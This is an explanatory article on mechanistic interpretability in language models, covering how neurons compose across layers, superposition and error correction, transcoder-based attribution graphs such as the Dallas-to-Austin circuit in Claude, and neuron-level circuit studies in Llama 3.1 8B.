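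Anyone with a model's weights can calculate w · v for every pair of neurons, but many of the results mean little. Two MLP blocks with 16,384 neurons each have 268 million connection weights between them. These all pass through the same stream of perhaps 4,096 dimensions, so training cannot set each one independently. Unrelated neurons also interfere. If 1,000 of them are active at strength 1, they disturb a later neuron's reading by about 0.5.

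*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, an Anthropic study published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, shows that such weights can be misleading. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer without normalisation, so that every product of this kind was constant. They then calculated about 331 million weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and next-token scores from the model's 2.9 million parameters. The largest weight from the token "IN" to a next-token score promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. A large connection weight is therefore a reason to examine a pair of neurons, but it doesn't show that the model uses the connection.

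### Carrying a feature to another position

If the early neuron is active at "not" and the later one at "good", an attention head has to carry the feature between them. The head applies a fixed matrix, W_OV, to what it reads and multiplies the result by an attention weight A, which depends on the text. Leaving normalisation aside, the later neuron receives

h A (w · W_OV v)

If the early neuron's activation is 2, the head gives "not" an attention weight of 0.7 and the product in brackets is 0.5, the later neuron receives 2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the head instead spreads its attention evenly over ten words, the later neuron receives only 0.1. Two neurons at different positions can therefore be strongly connected in one sentence and weakly connected in another, even though the model's learned weights are the same.

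### Exclusive-or in two layers

"Good" and "not bad" are favourable, while "bad" and "not good" are unfavourable. Of these four phrases, one is favourable if it contains a negation or a favourable word, but not both. This rule is exclusive-or, which no single ReLU neuron can compute.

Two neurons in successive layers can. Let a be 1 if there is a negation and b be 1 if the word is favourable. The first neuron computes an AND, h = ReLU(a + b − 1), and writes the result to the stream. The second tests a + b − 2h against a threshold of 0.5:

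| Phrase | a | b | h | a + b − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not bad | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| good | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| not good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This works because the residual stream still contains a and b when the second neuron reads it. In a network that passed on only the neurons' activations, the first layer would need another neuron just to carry a + b forward.

The connection weight between the two neurons must be −2. The first neuron could write h in a new direction, which the second neuron reads with a weight of −2. Alternatively, the first neuron's output vector could be −(f_a + f_b), where f_a and f_b are the directions of the two features. It would then erase both features from the stream whenever they occur together, and the second neuron would only need the weights f_a + f_b. This uses one fewer direction, but no later neuron could distinguish "not good"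 from "bad".

The test is correct when the features that are present have strengths anywhere between 0.75 and 1.5, as long as absent features stay at zero.

### Concepts that take many forms

Many concepts have several unrelated wordings, such as "United Kingdom" and "Great Britain" for the same country. Suppose a single neuron adds up evidence from these four words and must activate for both names. The weights for each name must then sum to more than the neuron's threshold, so all four weights must sum to more than twice the threshold. But the neuron must also stay inactive for the mismatched pairs "United Britain" and "Great Kingdom", which requires the same four weights to sum to at most twice the threshold, so no weights meet both requirements.

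Two layers can detect either "United Kingdom" or "Great Britain". In the first layer, one neuron computes the AND of "United" and "Kingdom", and another computes the AND of "Great" and "Britain". If both neurons write to the same direction, a neuron in the later layer can compute their OR by reading that direction. Adding another name takes one more neuron in the first layer and no change to the later neuron.

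You can write any yes/no function of yes/no features as an OR of ANDs, if the ANDs can also require that a feature is absent. Each AND matches one combination of features that should give "yes", and the OR checks whether any of them matches. Some functions need many ANDs. For example, testing whether an odd number of ten features is present this way takes 512 ANDs. A chain of nine exclusive-ors gives the same answer, since each step uses the result of the one before. Composition over many layers can therefore replace many separate cases with a few reusable steps.

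Small trained networks do learn ORs of ANDs, as the experiment with eight hidden pairs showed. Adler and colleagues also trained networks on the reverse form, an AND of ORs, such as "(A or B) and (C or D)". These networks still learned something close to an OR of ANDs by using negation, because the formula is false exactly when A and B are both absent or C and D are both absent. Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer. As Adler and colleagues say, it is speculative to suggest that graded versions of such formulas underlie much of what larger networks do.

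### Boundaries that bend

A neuron's boundary is always flat in the space of its own inputs, but it can bend in the space of the original input. Suppose an early neuron computes ReLU(b − 0.5), and a later neuron with a threshold of 1 weights a by 1 and the early neuron's output by −1. While b is below 0.5, the early neuron is inactive and the later neuron's boundary is the line a = 1. When b is above 0.5, the boundary is a = b + 0.5, so it turns by 45 degrees where the early neuron becomes active.

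In a network of ReLU neurons, each input produces a pattern of active and inactive neurons. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs with the same pattern form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. Within one polytope, the whole network is a single linear map plus a constant. The number of possible patterns doubles with each added neuron, so 20 neurons allow about a million. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) built an account of neural networks on these polytopes in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*.

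The total influence of one neuron on another depends on which neurons between them are active. Suppose neuron 1 has a direct connection weight of 0.3 to neuron 3, and neuron 2, which lies between them, adds an effect of −0.5 when it is active. A small increase in neuron 1's activation then raises the input to neuron 3 by 0.3 per unit in texts where neuron 2 is inactive and lowers it by 0.2 per unit in texts where neuron 2 is active.

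Black and colleagues tested whether the polytopes are related to meaning. In GPT-2, they recorded only whether each MLP neuron's pre-activation was above or below zero, and grouped tokens with similar patterns. One group in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained terms for patients in medical trials. In an image network, polytope boundaries were slightly denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. This difference grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.

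They also found that ordinary directions in GPT-2 had largely consistent meanings across polytopes, so the bends may matter little for many purposes. They were unsure whether the extra detail justified the difficulty of working with so many regions. In language models with GELU or SwiGLU neurons, the boundaries curve instead of bending sharply, and attention and normalisation distort them further.

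### Errors that grow with depth

Each reading of the stream includes some interference, so each activation is slightly wrong, and the error carries over to later neurons. Suppose a feature with a true strength of 1 arrives at 0.95, and each layer copies it with ReLU(2α − 1), where α is the strength it reads. This copies strengths of 0 and 1 correctly, but the error in 0.95 doubles at each layer, so the strength falls to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, then reaches 0 at the fifth layer.

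A pair of neurons can prevent this. *Rotations in Superposition*, a report on hand-built networks, uses

ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

which gives 0 for anything up to 0.25 and 1 for anything from 0.75 upwards. An error of 0.05 disappears in one step. An error of 0.3 shrinks to 0.1, but one of 0.6 grows to 0.7. A threshold therefore has to act while errors are still small, because it makes a large error worse.

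Features also have to stay sparse at every stage. A layer that computed the AND of every pair of features would turn five active features into ten, a second such layer would produce 45, and a third 990. A deep network can keep its features sparse only by passing on a small selection of the combinations it could compute.

Hänni and colleagues proved that a deep network can compute in superposition. Their network imitates a logical circuit with m gates in each layer, where each gate combines at most two features. It alternates between layers that compute ANDs and layers that only correct errors, so it needs twice as many layers as the circuit. Its width grows as m^(2/3) × s², ignoring logarithmic factors, where s is the maximum number of features active at any stage. The network gives the right answer on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that stay within this limit.

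The correction layers only work if the incoming interference is already down to about 1/√d, where d is the network's width, and if there are no more than about d^1.5 features. At a width of 4,096, that limit is about 260,000 features, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Adler and Shavit's layers instead avoid the build-up of error by recovering each result exactly and encoding it afresh, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

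### Whole circuits in superposition

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) extended the idea from logic gates to small neural networks of any kind. They argued that a large network with roughly kTn parameters could hold T small networks of n parameters each, as long as no more than k of them were active at once. The number of small networks it could hold would then grow with its number of weights instead of its number of neurons.

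Their calculation of how errors spread from layer to layer was wrong, and the errors in their design grow too quickly. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrects this with a new design, in which a network with D neurons per layer can hold up to about D²/(z²d²) circuits, again ignoring logarithms. Here d now stands for the width of one circuit, and z for the number of circuits active at once.

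The largest error in the new design develops over two layers. In layer 1, active circuits leak some of their signal into inactive ones that share their neurons. In layer 2, that signal returns to the active circuits as noise. Thresholds stop it from spreading among the inactive circuits, but the noise in the active ones still builds up from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq point out that toy models with only one computing layer don't have this problem, so they may learn solutions that would fail in a deeper network. In a preliminary experiment, Linsefors found that one-layer networks spread each circuit over many neurons, but used only a few neurons per circuit when the inputs were noisy, as they would be in a later layer.

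The corrected theory assumes that inactive circuits tolerate some noise and that circuits don't use one another's outputs. The second assumption is a serious limitation here because composition means using earlier outputs. Bushnaq and Mendel thought that circuits could be chained in series, but Linsefors and Bushnaq caution that their limit might not hold for circuits that interact.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the corrected theory on a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. The network held 557 circuits, each four neurons wide, which is about 2.2 times as many as would fit without sharing neurons. Each active circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector five times. Ignoring constant factors, the theory predicts an error of about 0.09 in layer 2 and 0.2 by the end, where an error of 1 is no better than guessing the average. In the actual network, even with one circuit active, the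 average circuit did better than guessing for only the first four rotations, and with two or three active, for only the first three.

The theory failed because it assumes that noise never activates an unused neuron. Once the noise was large enough to activate some, they let through more noise, which activated others, a failure the report calls a "seizure". One author said in a comment that the theory held when T(d/D)² was below 0.004. For this network, that cutoff allows 250 circuits, exactly the number that fit without sharing neurons. If the same cutoff applied to a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, it would allow 25,000 circuits instead of 2,500, so sharing may only help in wide networks.

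The worst cases were much worse than the average. With three circuits active, at least one of the 557 failed on some input after a single rotation. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues more generally that a layer with enough outputs can make a mistake on most inputs even if its average error rate is below 10⁻²¹. A rare mistake matters for composition if a later neuron depends on the output that is wrong.

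Real models may avoid the problem by having fewer independent circuits. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" both lead to "Paris", so their circuits can share neurons without keeping their results separate. In very early results from GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq reports rarely finding more independent pieces of circuitry than there are neurons in a layer.

### Looking for error correction in trained models

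If a model corrects errors, small changes to its residual stream should fade instead of spreading. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the stream slightly at an early layer and measured how much this changed it near the final layer. Rotations had little effect below a certain angle, but the effect rose quickly beyond it.

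Error correction should remove noise but preserve features, so the model should respond to a smaller change along one feature's direction than along a mixture of two. To find likely feature directions, the researchers compared activations on pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They summarised the response to mixtures with an exponent p. If p is 2, only the overall size of the change matters, so an equal mixture is as effective as either direction alone. If p is larger, a change along the mixture has to be larger to have the same effect.

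For these directions, p was about 2.3, compared with about 2 for random directions and for the directions along which activations vary most. Error correction predicts this pattern, but the effect is small. If the model is equally sensitive to both directions, a p of 2.3 means that a mixture has to go only about 5% further. The experiment also doesn't show which neurons do the correcting, or whether the model computes in superposition at all. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) found similar shared codes in a trained toy network, but it leaves open whether anything like Hänni and colleagues' correction layers appears in deeper trained networks.

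### Series, reinforcement and parallel votes

Neurons in several layers can contribute to the same prediction without composing. Suppose an early neuron E and a later neuron L are both active before a British price, and ablating either one lowers the score of "pounds". At least three arrangements would produce this result:

- **Series.** E writes "United Kingdom". L reads that feature and writes "pounds".
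- **Reinforcement.** E writes "pounds" weakly. L reads the same direction and adds more of it, as many conditional enrichment neurons appear to do.
- **Parallel votes.** E responds to "Britain" and L to "London", which attention has copied from elsewhere in the text. Each adds to "pounds", and neither affects the other.

Only the series arrangement turns one feature into another. To help tell the three arrangements apart, researchers can subtract E's output from what L reads, while leaving it in the residual stream for every other component. L's activation will fall in the first two but not in the third.

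Researchers can also distinguish series from reinforcement by silencing L, holding all other later neurons at their original activations, and increasing E's output. In the reinforcement case, this restores the score of "pounds", because E writes in the same direction as L. In the series case, it doesn't restore the score, because E writes "United Kingdom" and L was the neuron that turned it into "pounds".

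| Arrangement | L's activation when E is removed from its input | Score of "pounds" when L is silent and E is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Series | falls | stays low |
| Reinforcement | falls | recovers |
| Parallel votes | unchanged | recovers |

In both tests, researchers must hold the attention weights and the normalisation at their original values. Otherwise, removing E could change L's activation merely by changing where a head attends or how long the stream vector is. If other neurons carry E's signal to L, researchers must also let those neurons respond in the first test, or they will miss the indirect connection.

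These tests can miss a connection in an OR of ANDs. If a text contains both "Great Britain" and "United Kingdom", L may stay active after researchers remove the neuron that detects one of the names, because the other name is enough to activate it. They would then mistake a series arrangement for parallel votes. To avoid this, they must either use texts that contain only one form of the concept or remove the detectors for all its forms together.

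## Circuits traced through several layers

To show that a trained model combines steps, researchers must follow a feature from the neurons that write it to the neurons that read it, on a real prompt. For example, a model completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" could first work out "Texas" and then find that state's capital, or it could have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". Both routes give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

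### Tracing a feature through an MLP block

Suppose a researcher has used a sparse autoencoder to find feature directions in the residual stream before and after an MLP block, and wants to know which earlier features produced a later "Texas" feature. The earlier features affect the later ones through thousands of neurons. Each neuron applies a nonlinearity, so the effect of one feature on another depends on everything else in the stream.

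A transcoder gets around this problem by replacing the block with a wider one:

MLP(x) ≈ Σ_k z_k d_k + c, where z_k = ReLU(e_k · x + b_k)

Like a neuron, each transcoder feature k has input weights e_k, a bias b_k and an output vector d_k. There are many more features than neurons, but training penalises activity, so only a few are active at any token. Leaving attention aside, feature k's contribution to feature m in a later layer follows the same formula as for two neurons, z_k (d_k · e_m) / r, where r is again the normalisation factor. A researcher can rank all such contributions to "Texas", then do the same for the features that contributed most, and continue back to the input tokens.

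Far fewer terms matter when tracing transcoder features than when tracing neurons, and each term is more likely to have a clear meaning. However, the transcoder only approximates the block, and a sparser transcoder usually approximates it less well.

### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called the cross-layer transcoder and tested it on an 18-layer language model. A feature in layer 10 reads the stream only at layer 10, but it has a separate output vector for the MLP output of that layer and each later one. If ten layers in a row each strengthen "Texas", a single feature can represent all ten. This keeps the resulting diagrams short, because they don't show this repetition as a chain of steps.

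For each prompt, the method then builds a replacement model in three stages:

1. It substitutes transcoder features for the MLP neurons.
2. It fixes the attention weights and the normalisation at the values they had in the original model.
3. It adds an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original, to make up the difference.

With these parts fixed, each feature's pre-activation is a sum of contributions from earlier features, error nodes and input tokens. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for the method, calculates the direct effect of every active feature, error node and token on every other feature and on the scores of possible next tokens. Researchers prune the weak arrows and manually group features with similar meanings and roles.

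The method has spread beyond Anthropic. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to a mechanism that researchers already understood.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace the Dallas question through Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. The resulting graph had two paths that met near the end. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features. In the other, features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which promote the name of some capital city. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both activated "say Austin". The graph also contained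 a shortcut, so the model used two-step reasoning and something closer to memorisation at the same time.

A graph describes the replacement model, and the original model might work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened in Claude itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, then measured the other groups. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital". Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". Inhibiting "Dallas" also made the model name other state capitals, while inhibiting "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals.

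They also swapped the middle step, using a group of "California" features found with a matching question about Oakland. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain this answer. Later parts of the model must have used whichever US state was represented in the residual stream. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some of those features had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less well into a circuit for states.

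"California" features could still promote "Sacramento" in any context, without a later step that looks up capitals. The result of inhibiting the "say a capital" features is evidence against this, because a direct link between state and city wouldn't depend on those features.

Some of the measured effects are weaker evidence than they seem. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a feature, they held activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so the effects on other features up to that layer had to match the direct effects in the graph, whatever the original model would have done. They regard the changes in the model's answers as the most important evidence, because this problem doesn't affect those answers.

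### A rhyme planned one line ahead

In a second example from the same study, the circuit spans many tokens. Claude was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for the sound of "it" activated features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". The rhyme features were active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line, and later promoted "rabbit" as its last word.

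Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they intervened at the line break. The chain is therefore a real sequence in which a sound leads to a candidate word, and attention carries the result forward to influence a later prediction.

Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. In the others, the transcoder may lack a feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned.

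### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes, and they say that even these capture a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas graph is good evidence that two-step recall occurs in Claude, but it can't show how often it occurs.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. An arrow from an error node shows that something in the original model affected a feature, but not what it was. According to *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, these nodes often carry a considerable share of the causal influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts. This matters more for long chains. If labelled features account for 80% of the influence on each step, only 64% of the influence on the final answer can be traced back through two steps, and about half through three.

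The transcoder can also get the number of steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found, in a toy model whose true circuit was known, that such a transcoder can replace a deep chain with a sum of one-step circuits that gives the same output. An example shows how this could happen. Suppose layer 1 of a model computes "A and B", and layer 2 combines the result with C. A transcoder could instead use one feature in layer 1,

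ReLU(A + B + C − 2)

and let it write directly to the output of layer 2. The answer is the same, but the intermediate result has disappeared from the graph. Training even rewards this, because one active feature costs less than two under a penalty on activity.

The paper also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and ordinary transcoders sometimes implied very different circuits for the same behaviour. This error makes a model look shallower than it is, so it is no reason to doubt the "Texas" step, but it could exaggerate the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

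### Subject–verb agreement with 200 neurons

Circuits made of neurons have no error nodes, because neurons are parts of the original model. Arora and colleagues tested whether such circuits are small enough to study, using unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which Llama 3.1 8B has to continue with "have" instead of "has". They used four sentence templates, with 300 pairs of singular and plural versions to find each circuit and 40 to test it.

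Two measures describe how well a circuit accounts for a behaviour. Let m be the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything ablated) / (m of the full model − m with everything ablated)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing outside the circuit should be able to produce the behaviour.

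For example, suppose m is 5 in the full model and 1 when every neuron is ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. If ablating the circuit leaves m at 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. Completeness can reveal redundancy. If a model had two separate mechanisms that could each produce the full m alone, either one would have a faithfulness near 1, but its completeness would also be near 1, since the other mechanism would keep m near 5 after the ablation.

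About 200 neurons were enough to bring both measures close to their ideal values. Llama 3.1 8B has almost 459,000 neurons. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of different neurons may be even smaller than 200. The circuit's size also depends on the ablation method. Neurons outside the circuit keep their average activation over the test sentences, so they continue to provide whatever information those sentences have in common. The 200 neurons therefore account for the choice between singular and plural, but not for the model's knowledge that a verb should come next.

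The result also depended on how Arora and colleagues ranked neurons. They multiplied the change in a neuron's activation between the singular and plural versions by the gradient, which estimates how much the verb scores respond to that neuron. A standard version of this method made neurons look somewhat less sparse than the features of a sparse autoencoder. The gap closed when they treated the normalisation, the attention weights and the sigmoid part of SiLU as constants when calculating the gradient.

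Gated neurons need one more correction, because multiplying each reading by its gradient counts the activation twice. If a neuron's gate reading is 3 and its second reading is 2, its activation is 5.72. With the sigmoid held constant, the activation is proportional to the product of the two readings, so the multiplication assigns 5.72 to each. Halving both contributions restores the correct total. Without this step, a path's apparent influence would double at every gated block it passed through.

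The positions and layers of the neurons suggest at least two stages. For sentences like the one about the secretaries, the highest-ranked neurons at the subject and the following preposition were mostly in the middle layers, including one in layer 17 that responds to plural nouns in several languages. The highest-ranked neurons at the last word before the verb were in layers 29 to 31, and many respond to pronouns or verb forms. It seems that the model first detects whether the subject is singular or plural, then attention carries this information forward, and late neurons use it to select the verb.

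A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness, an average of 100 per neuron. A diagram with a handful of arrows therefore leaves out most of what the circuit does.

### The Dallas question in Llama

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as one of 50 questions about state capitals. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 whose automated descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups:

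| Group | Layers, counted from 0 | Example of what a neuron responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 3 to 20 | the word "capital" in several languages |
| State | 0 to 21 | statehood |
| Dallas | 0 and 5 | places in Texas |
| Texas | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 17 to 23 | phrases about capitals |
| Say Austin | 30 and 31 | words ending in "un" |

The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, which is striking because the model and the kind of unit are different. But a person chose these 23 neurons by their descriptions, with the earlier result available, and left out the other 91%. The interventions are a better test. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For every group except "State", this changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label would suggest. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas"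 group, the model still named state capitals, but of other states.

One neuron in layer 23, which is active at "is" in sentences about state capitals, had a large effect by itself. Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the 50 questions by setting the neuron's activation somewhere between zero and twice its normal value. One would expect this if the stream already contains "Texas" and the neuron helps to turn a state into its capital.

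However, the neurons don't follow a simple sequence across the layers. One "Texas" neuron is in layer 6 and the other is in layer 21, after the first "say a capital" neurons. The later one may strengthen an answer that the model has already worked out, or supply it to a different token. Steering a whole group of neurons can't show which of these it does.

### Groups found without choosing a task

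Both Dallas studies started from a question that seems to need two steps, which made them likely to find two steps. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked first for groups of neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses together, and only then asked what each group does.

They ran the model on ten million prompts, mostly educational web pages, Wikipedia articles and mathematical text. For each prompt, they picked the five neurons that most influenced the predicted next token in each layer except the last two. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting graph into tightly linked groups. They kept groups of up to 128 neurons and tested them on another ten million prompts.

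The tests compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention, using a measure called KL divergence. It is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of the next token, a value of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to 82%, and 0.7 means that it has fallen to about half. For some set of layers, a group had to pass three tests:

- Ablating the group in those layers changes the prediction by at least 0.7.
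- Ablating every other MLP neuron in those layers, while keeping the group, changes it by at most 0.2.
- Ablating the group and the other neurons together changes it by at least 0.7, so those layers matter for the prediction.

In the last two tests, the researchers also left intact a few "always on" neurons, which are among the most influential for more than 20% of prompts. Four of these are in the layers of the group described below. Arora and colleagues had already excluded three of these four from their circuits because those neurons appeared in every task.

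| Requirement | Held-out prompts that meet it |
|---|---|
| One layer or more | 10.3% |
| Four layers or more | 8.7% |
| Twelve layers or more | 3.3% |
| One layer or more, group of at most 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| Eight layers or more, group of at most 16 neurons | 2.5% |

Chance accounts for part of this. In a separate run with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer. The shuffled groups still passed for 2.9% of prompts, while the real ones passed for 9.9%. Some groups probably pass because they contain one very influential neuron, whatever the others do.

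A group of neurons that passes the test across twelve layers does not explain the whole prediction, because the attention heads and the other 20 MLP blocks still run normally. The neurons might also all add to the same direction instead of performing twelve successive steps.

### Six neurons for "an"

One group of six neurons makes the model predict a word that starts with a vowel after the article "an". The neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, one in each. Shilov and colleagues tested the group on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". Ablating the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. When they instead kept those six and the four "always on" neurons, and ablated the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was only 0.053.

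Ablating the six neurons did more damage than ablating almost everything in the six layers, which gave 3.15. This may be because the remaining neurons promote words that fit the topic but start with a consonant, and the six normally outweigh them.

If the six formed a chain in which each needed the one before, removing any of them would break it. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations on 100 prompts, with the other neurons in those layers ablated:

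| Neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest. It produces most of the effect on its own but adds little when the other five are present. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

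Ablating one neuron at a time can make every neuron look unimportant when several of them support the same prediction. Suppose the log-odds that the next word starts with a vowel are −4 without six particular neurons, and each of those neurons adds 2. Together they raise the log-odds to 8, which is a probability of 99.97%. Removing one neuron lowers the probability only to 99.75%, but removing all six lowers it to 1.8%.

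The task needs little composition, because "an" is the current token and a neuron in the first layer could detect it. The results don't rule out every connection among the six, since the early ones may still strengthen a direction that the later ones read. They also don't show what later layers do with the combined signal.

Other groups are less redundant. In a group of seven neurons that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron could be a necessary step in a chain, or it could just contribute far more directly to the output than the other six.

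### Which groups appear at which depth

Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort 5,281 groups by their apparent function. The labels may be wrong or too broad in places, but they give a rough picture of what the search found:

| Function | Share of groups | Share of prompts these groups explain |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
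| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic vocabulary | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing a word from its first part | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Neurons that complete words are most common in layer 0, with a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Neurons for retrieval and computation, including a group for addition, peak around layers 17 to 22. Grammar neurons are mostly in layer 18 and later, and neurons that promote or suppress particular tokens are in the last layers searched.

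This order fits a model that processes words first, retrieves information next and adjusts its prediction at the end. But as with the earlier studies of depth, the order alone doesn't show that any group uses another's output. The order also has clear exceptions. The "an" group performs a grammatical task entirely in layers 2 to 14, and a group that detects the plural ending "-s" is in layers 0 to 6.

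### When the first step comes too late

Neurons that build on each other's outputs must be in the right order across layers, a constraint that doesn't apply to neurons contributing in parallel. A model runs each layer once per token, in a fixed order. If the neurons that map a state to its capital are in layer 18, but "Texas" doesn't appear in the residual stream until layer 20, those neurons can't use it. The model may then fail even though its weights encode both facts.

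Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this problem with prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They found that models work out the middle answer, John Lennon, in earlier layers and only then begin the second step. For questions that a model got wrong, they copied the residual stream from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue, which gave the later steps another chance to use the middle answer. In the best case, more than half of the failures could be corrected by some choice of layers.

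That figure is an upper estimate of how many failures are due to timing. The researchers counted a success if any of many pairs of layers worked, and running some layers twice could help for other reasons. But having the intermediate answer earlier would help little if the final answer came from independent contributions, so the result supports the view that the steps happen in order.

A model can also avoid the limit by writing down the intermediate answer. Once "Texas" is part of the text, it enters the stream at the first layer, and the model can use all its layers for the second step.

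### How much of the traced behaviour is serial

There is strong evidence that models answer the Dallas question through a series of steps. In Claude, changing the middle step changes the answer as predicted, and suppressing that step in Llama does too. The planned rhyme also involves a sequence of steps, and subject–verb agreement probably does. People can name two or three steps in each of these chains, but the models have dozens of layers. Many of the other layers may strengthen results, adjust probabilities or do work that nobody has labelled.

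Most of the groups that Shilov and colleagues found look shallower. Completing "each other" or suppressing one overused word doesn't obviously need an intermediate result. Groups labeled as retrieval and computation are the most likely to need one, but they account for fewer than 0.2% of all held-out prompts.

That number doesn't measure how rare serial composition is. The search examined only the last token of each prompt, while the chains for Dallas, the rhyme and agreement all pass through earlier tokens. It also looked for groups of neurons that recur across prompts, so it would miss a chain that uses different neurons for each state or subject. For about 90% of prompts, it found no group at all. The computation in those prompts may be spread over many neurons, and it could be either deep or shallow.

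Serial composition is therefore well established for a few behaviours, but nobody has measured how much of a model's overall behaviour depends on it. A fair estimate would require applying the tests for series arrangements described earlier to every token position in randomly chosen prompts.

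## Two harder cases: recalling facts and adding numbers

The Dallas question has a middle step that people can name, "Texas", and researchers could change the answer by changing that step. Facts and numbers are harder to explain this way. Nothing in the name "Michael Jordan" indicates that he plays basketball, so a model has to memorise the link, and there may be no meaningful middle step to find. Numbers have an order, and hours and months also repeat in cycles. A direction that is simply present or absent represents these patterns poorly.

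### The search for stored facts

In 2022, researchers used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT-style models recall facts. They added noise to the subject's name until the model could no longer answer correctly, then restored one component at a time to its value from the noise-free run. Restoring MLP blocks in the middle layers at the last token of the name most reliably recovered the correct answer.

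Other researchers searched for "knowledge neurons" in BERT by estimating how much each neuron contributed to an answer, such as "Baku" for the capital of Azerbaijan, and selecting the most influential ones. Raising these neurons' activations made the correct answer more likely, and lowering them made it less likely, even when the researchers reworded the question.

Both lines of work are now mainly of historical interest, and both met serious objections. Their results pointed to different layers, since the BERT neurons were mostly in the upper ones. Critics also applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar and found "singular" and "plural" neurons, so the method finds neurons that influence a word, whether or not that word expresses a fact about the world.

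Researchers were better able to change a fact in a model by always editing the same early-to-middle MLP layer than by editing the layers that causal tracing identified. If causal tracing showed where a model stores a fact, the layers it identified should have been the best ones to edit.

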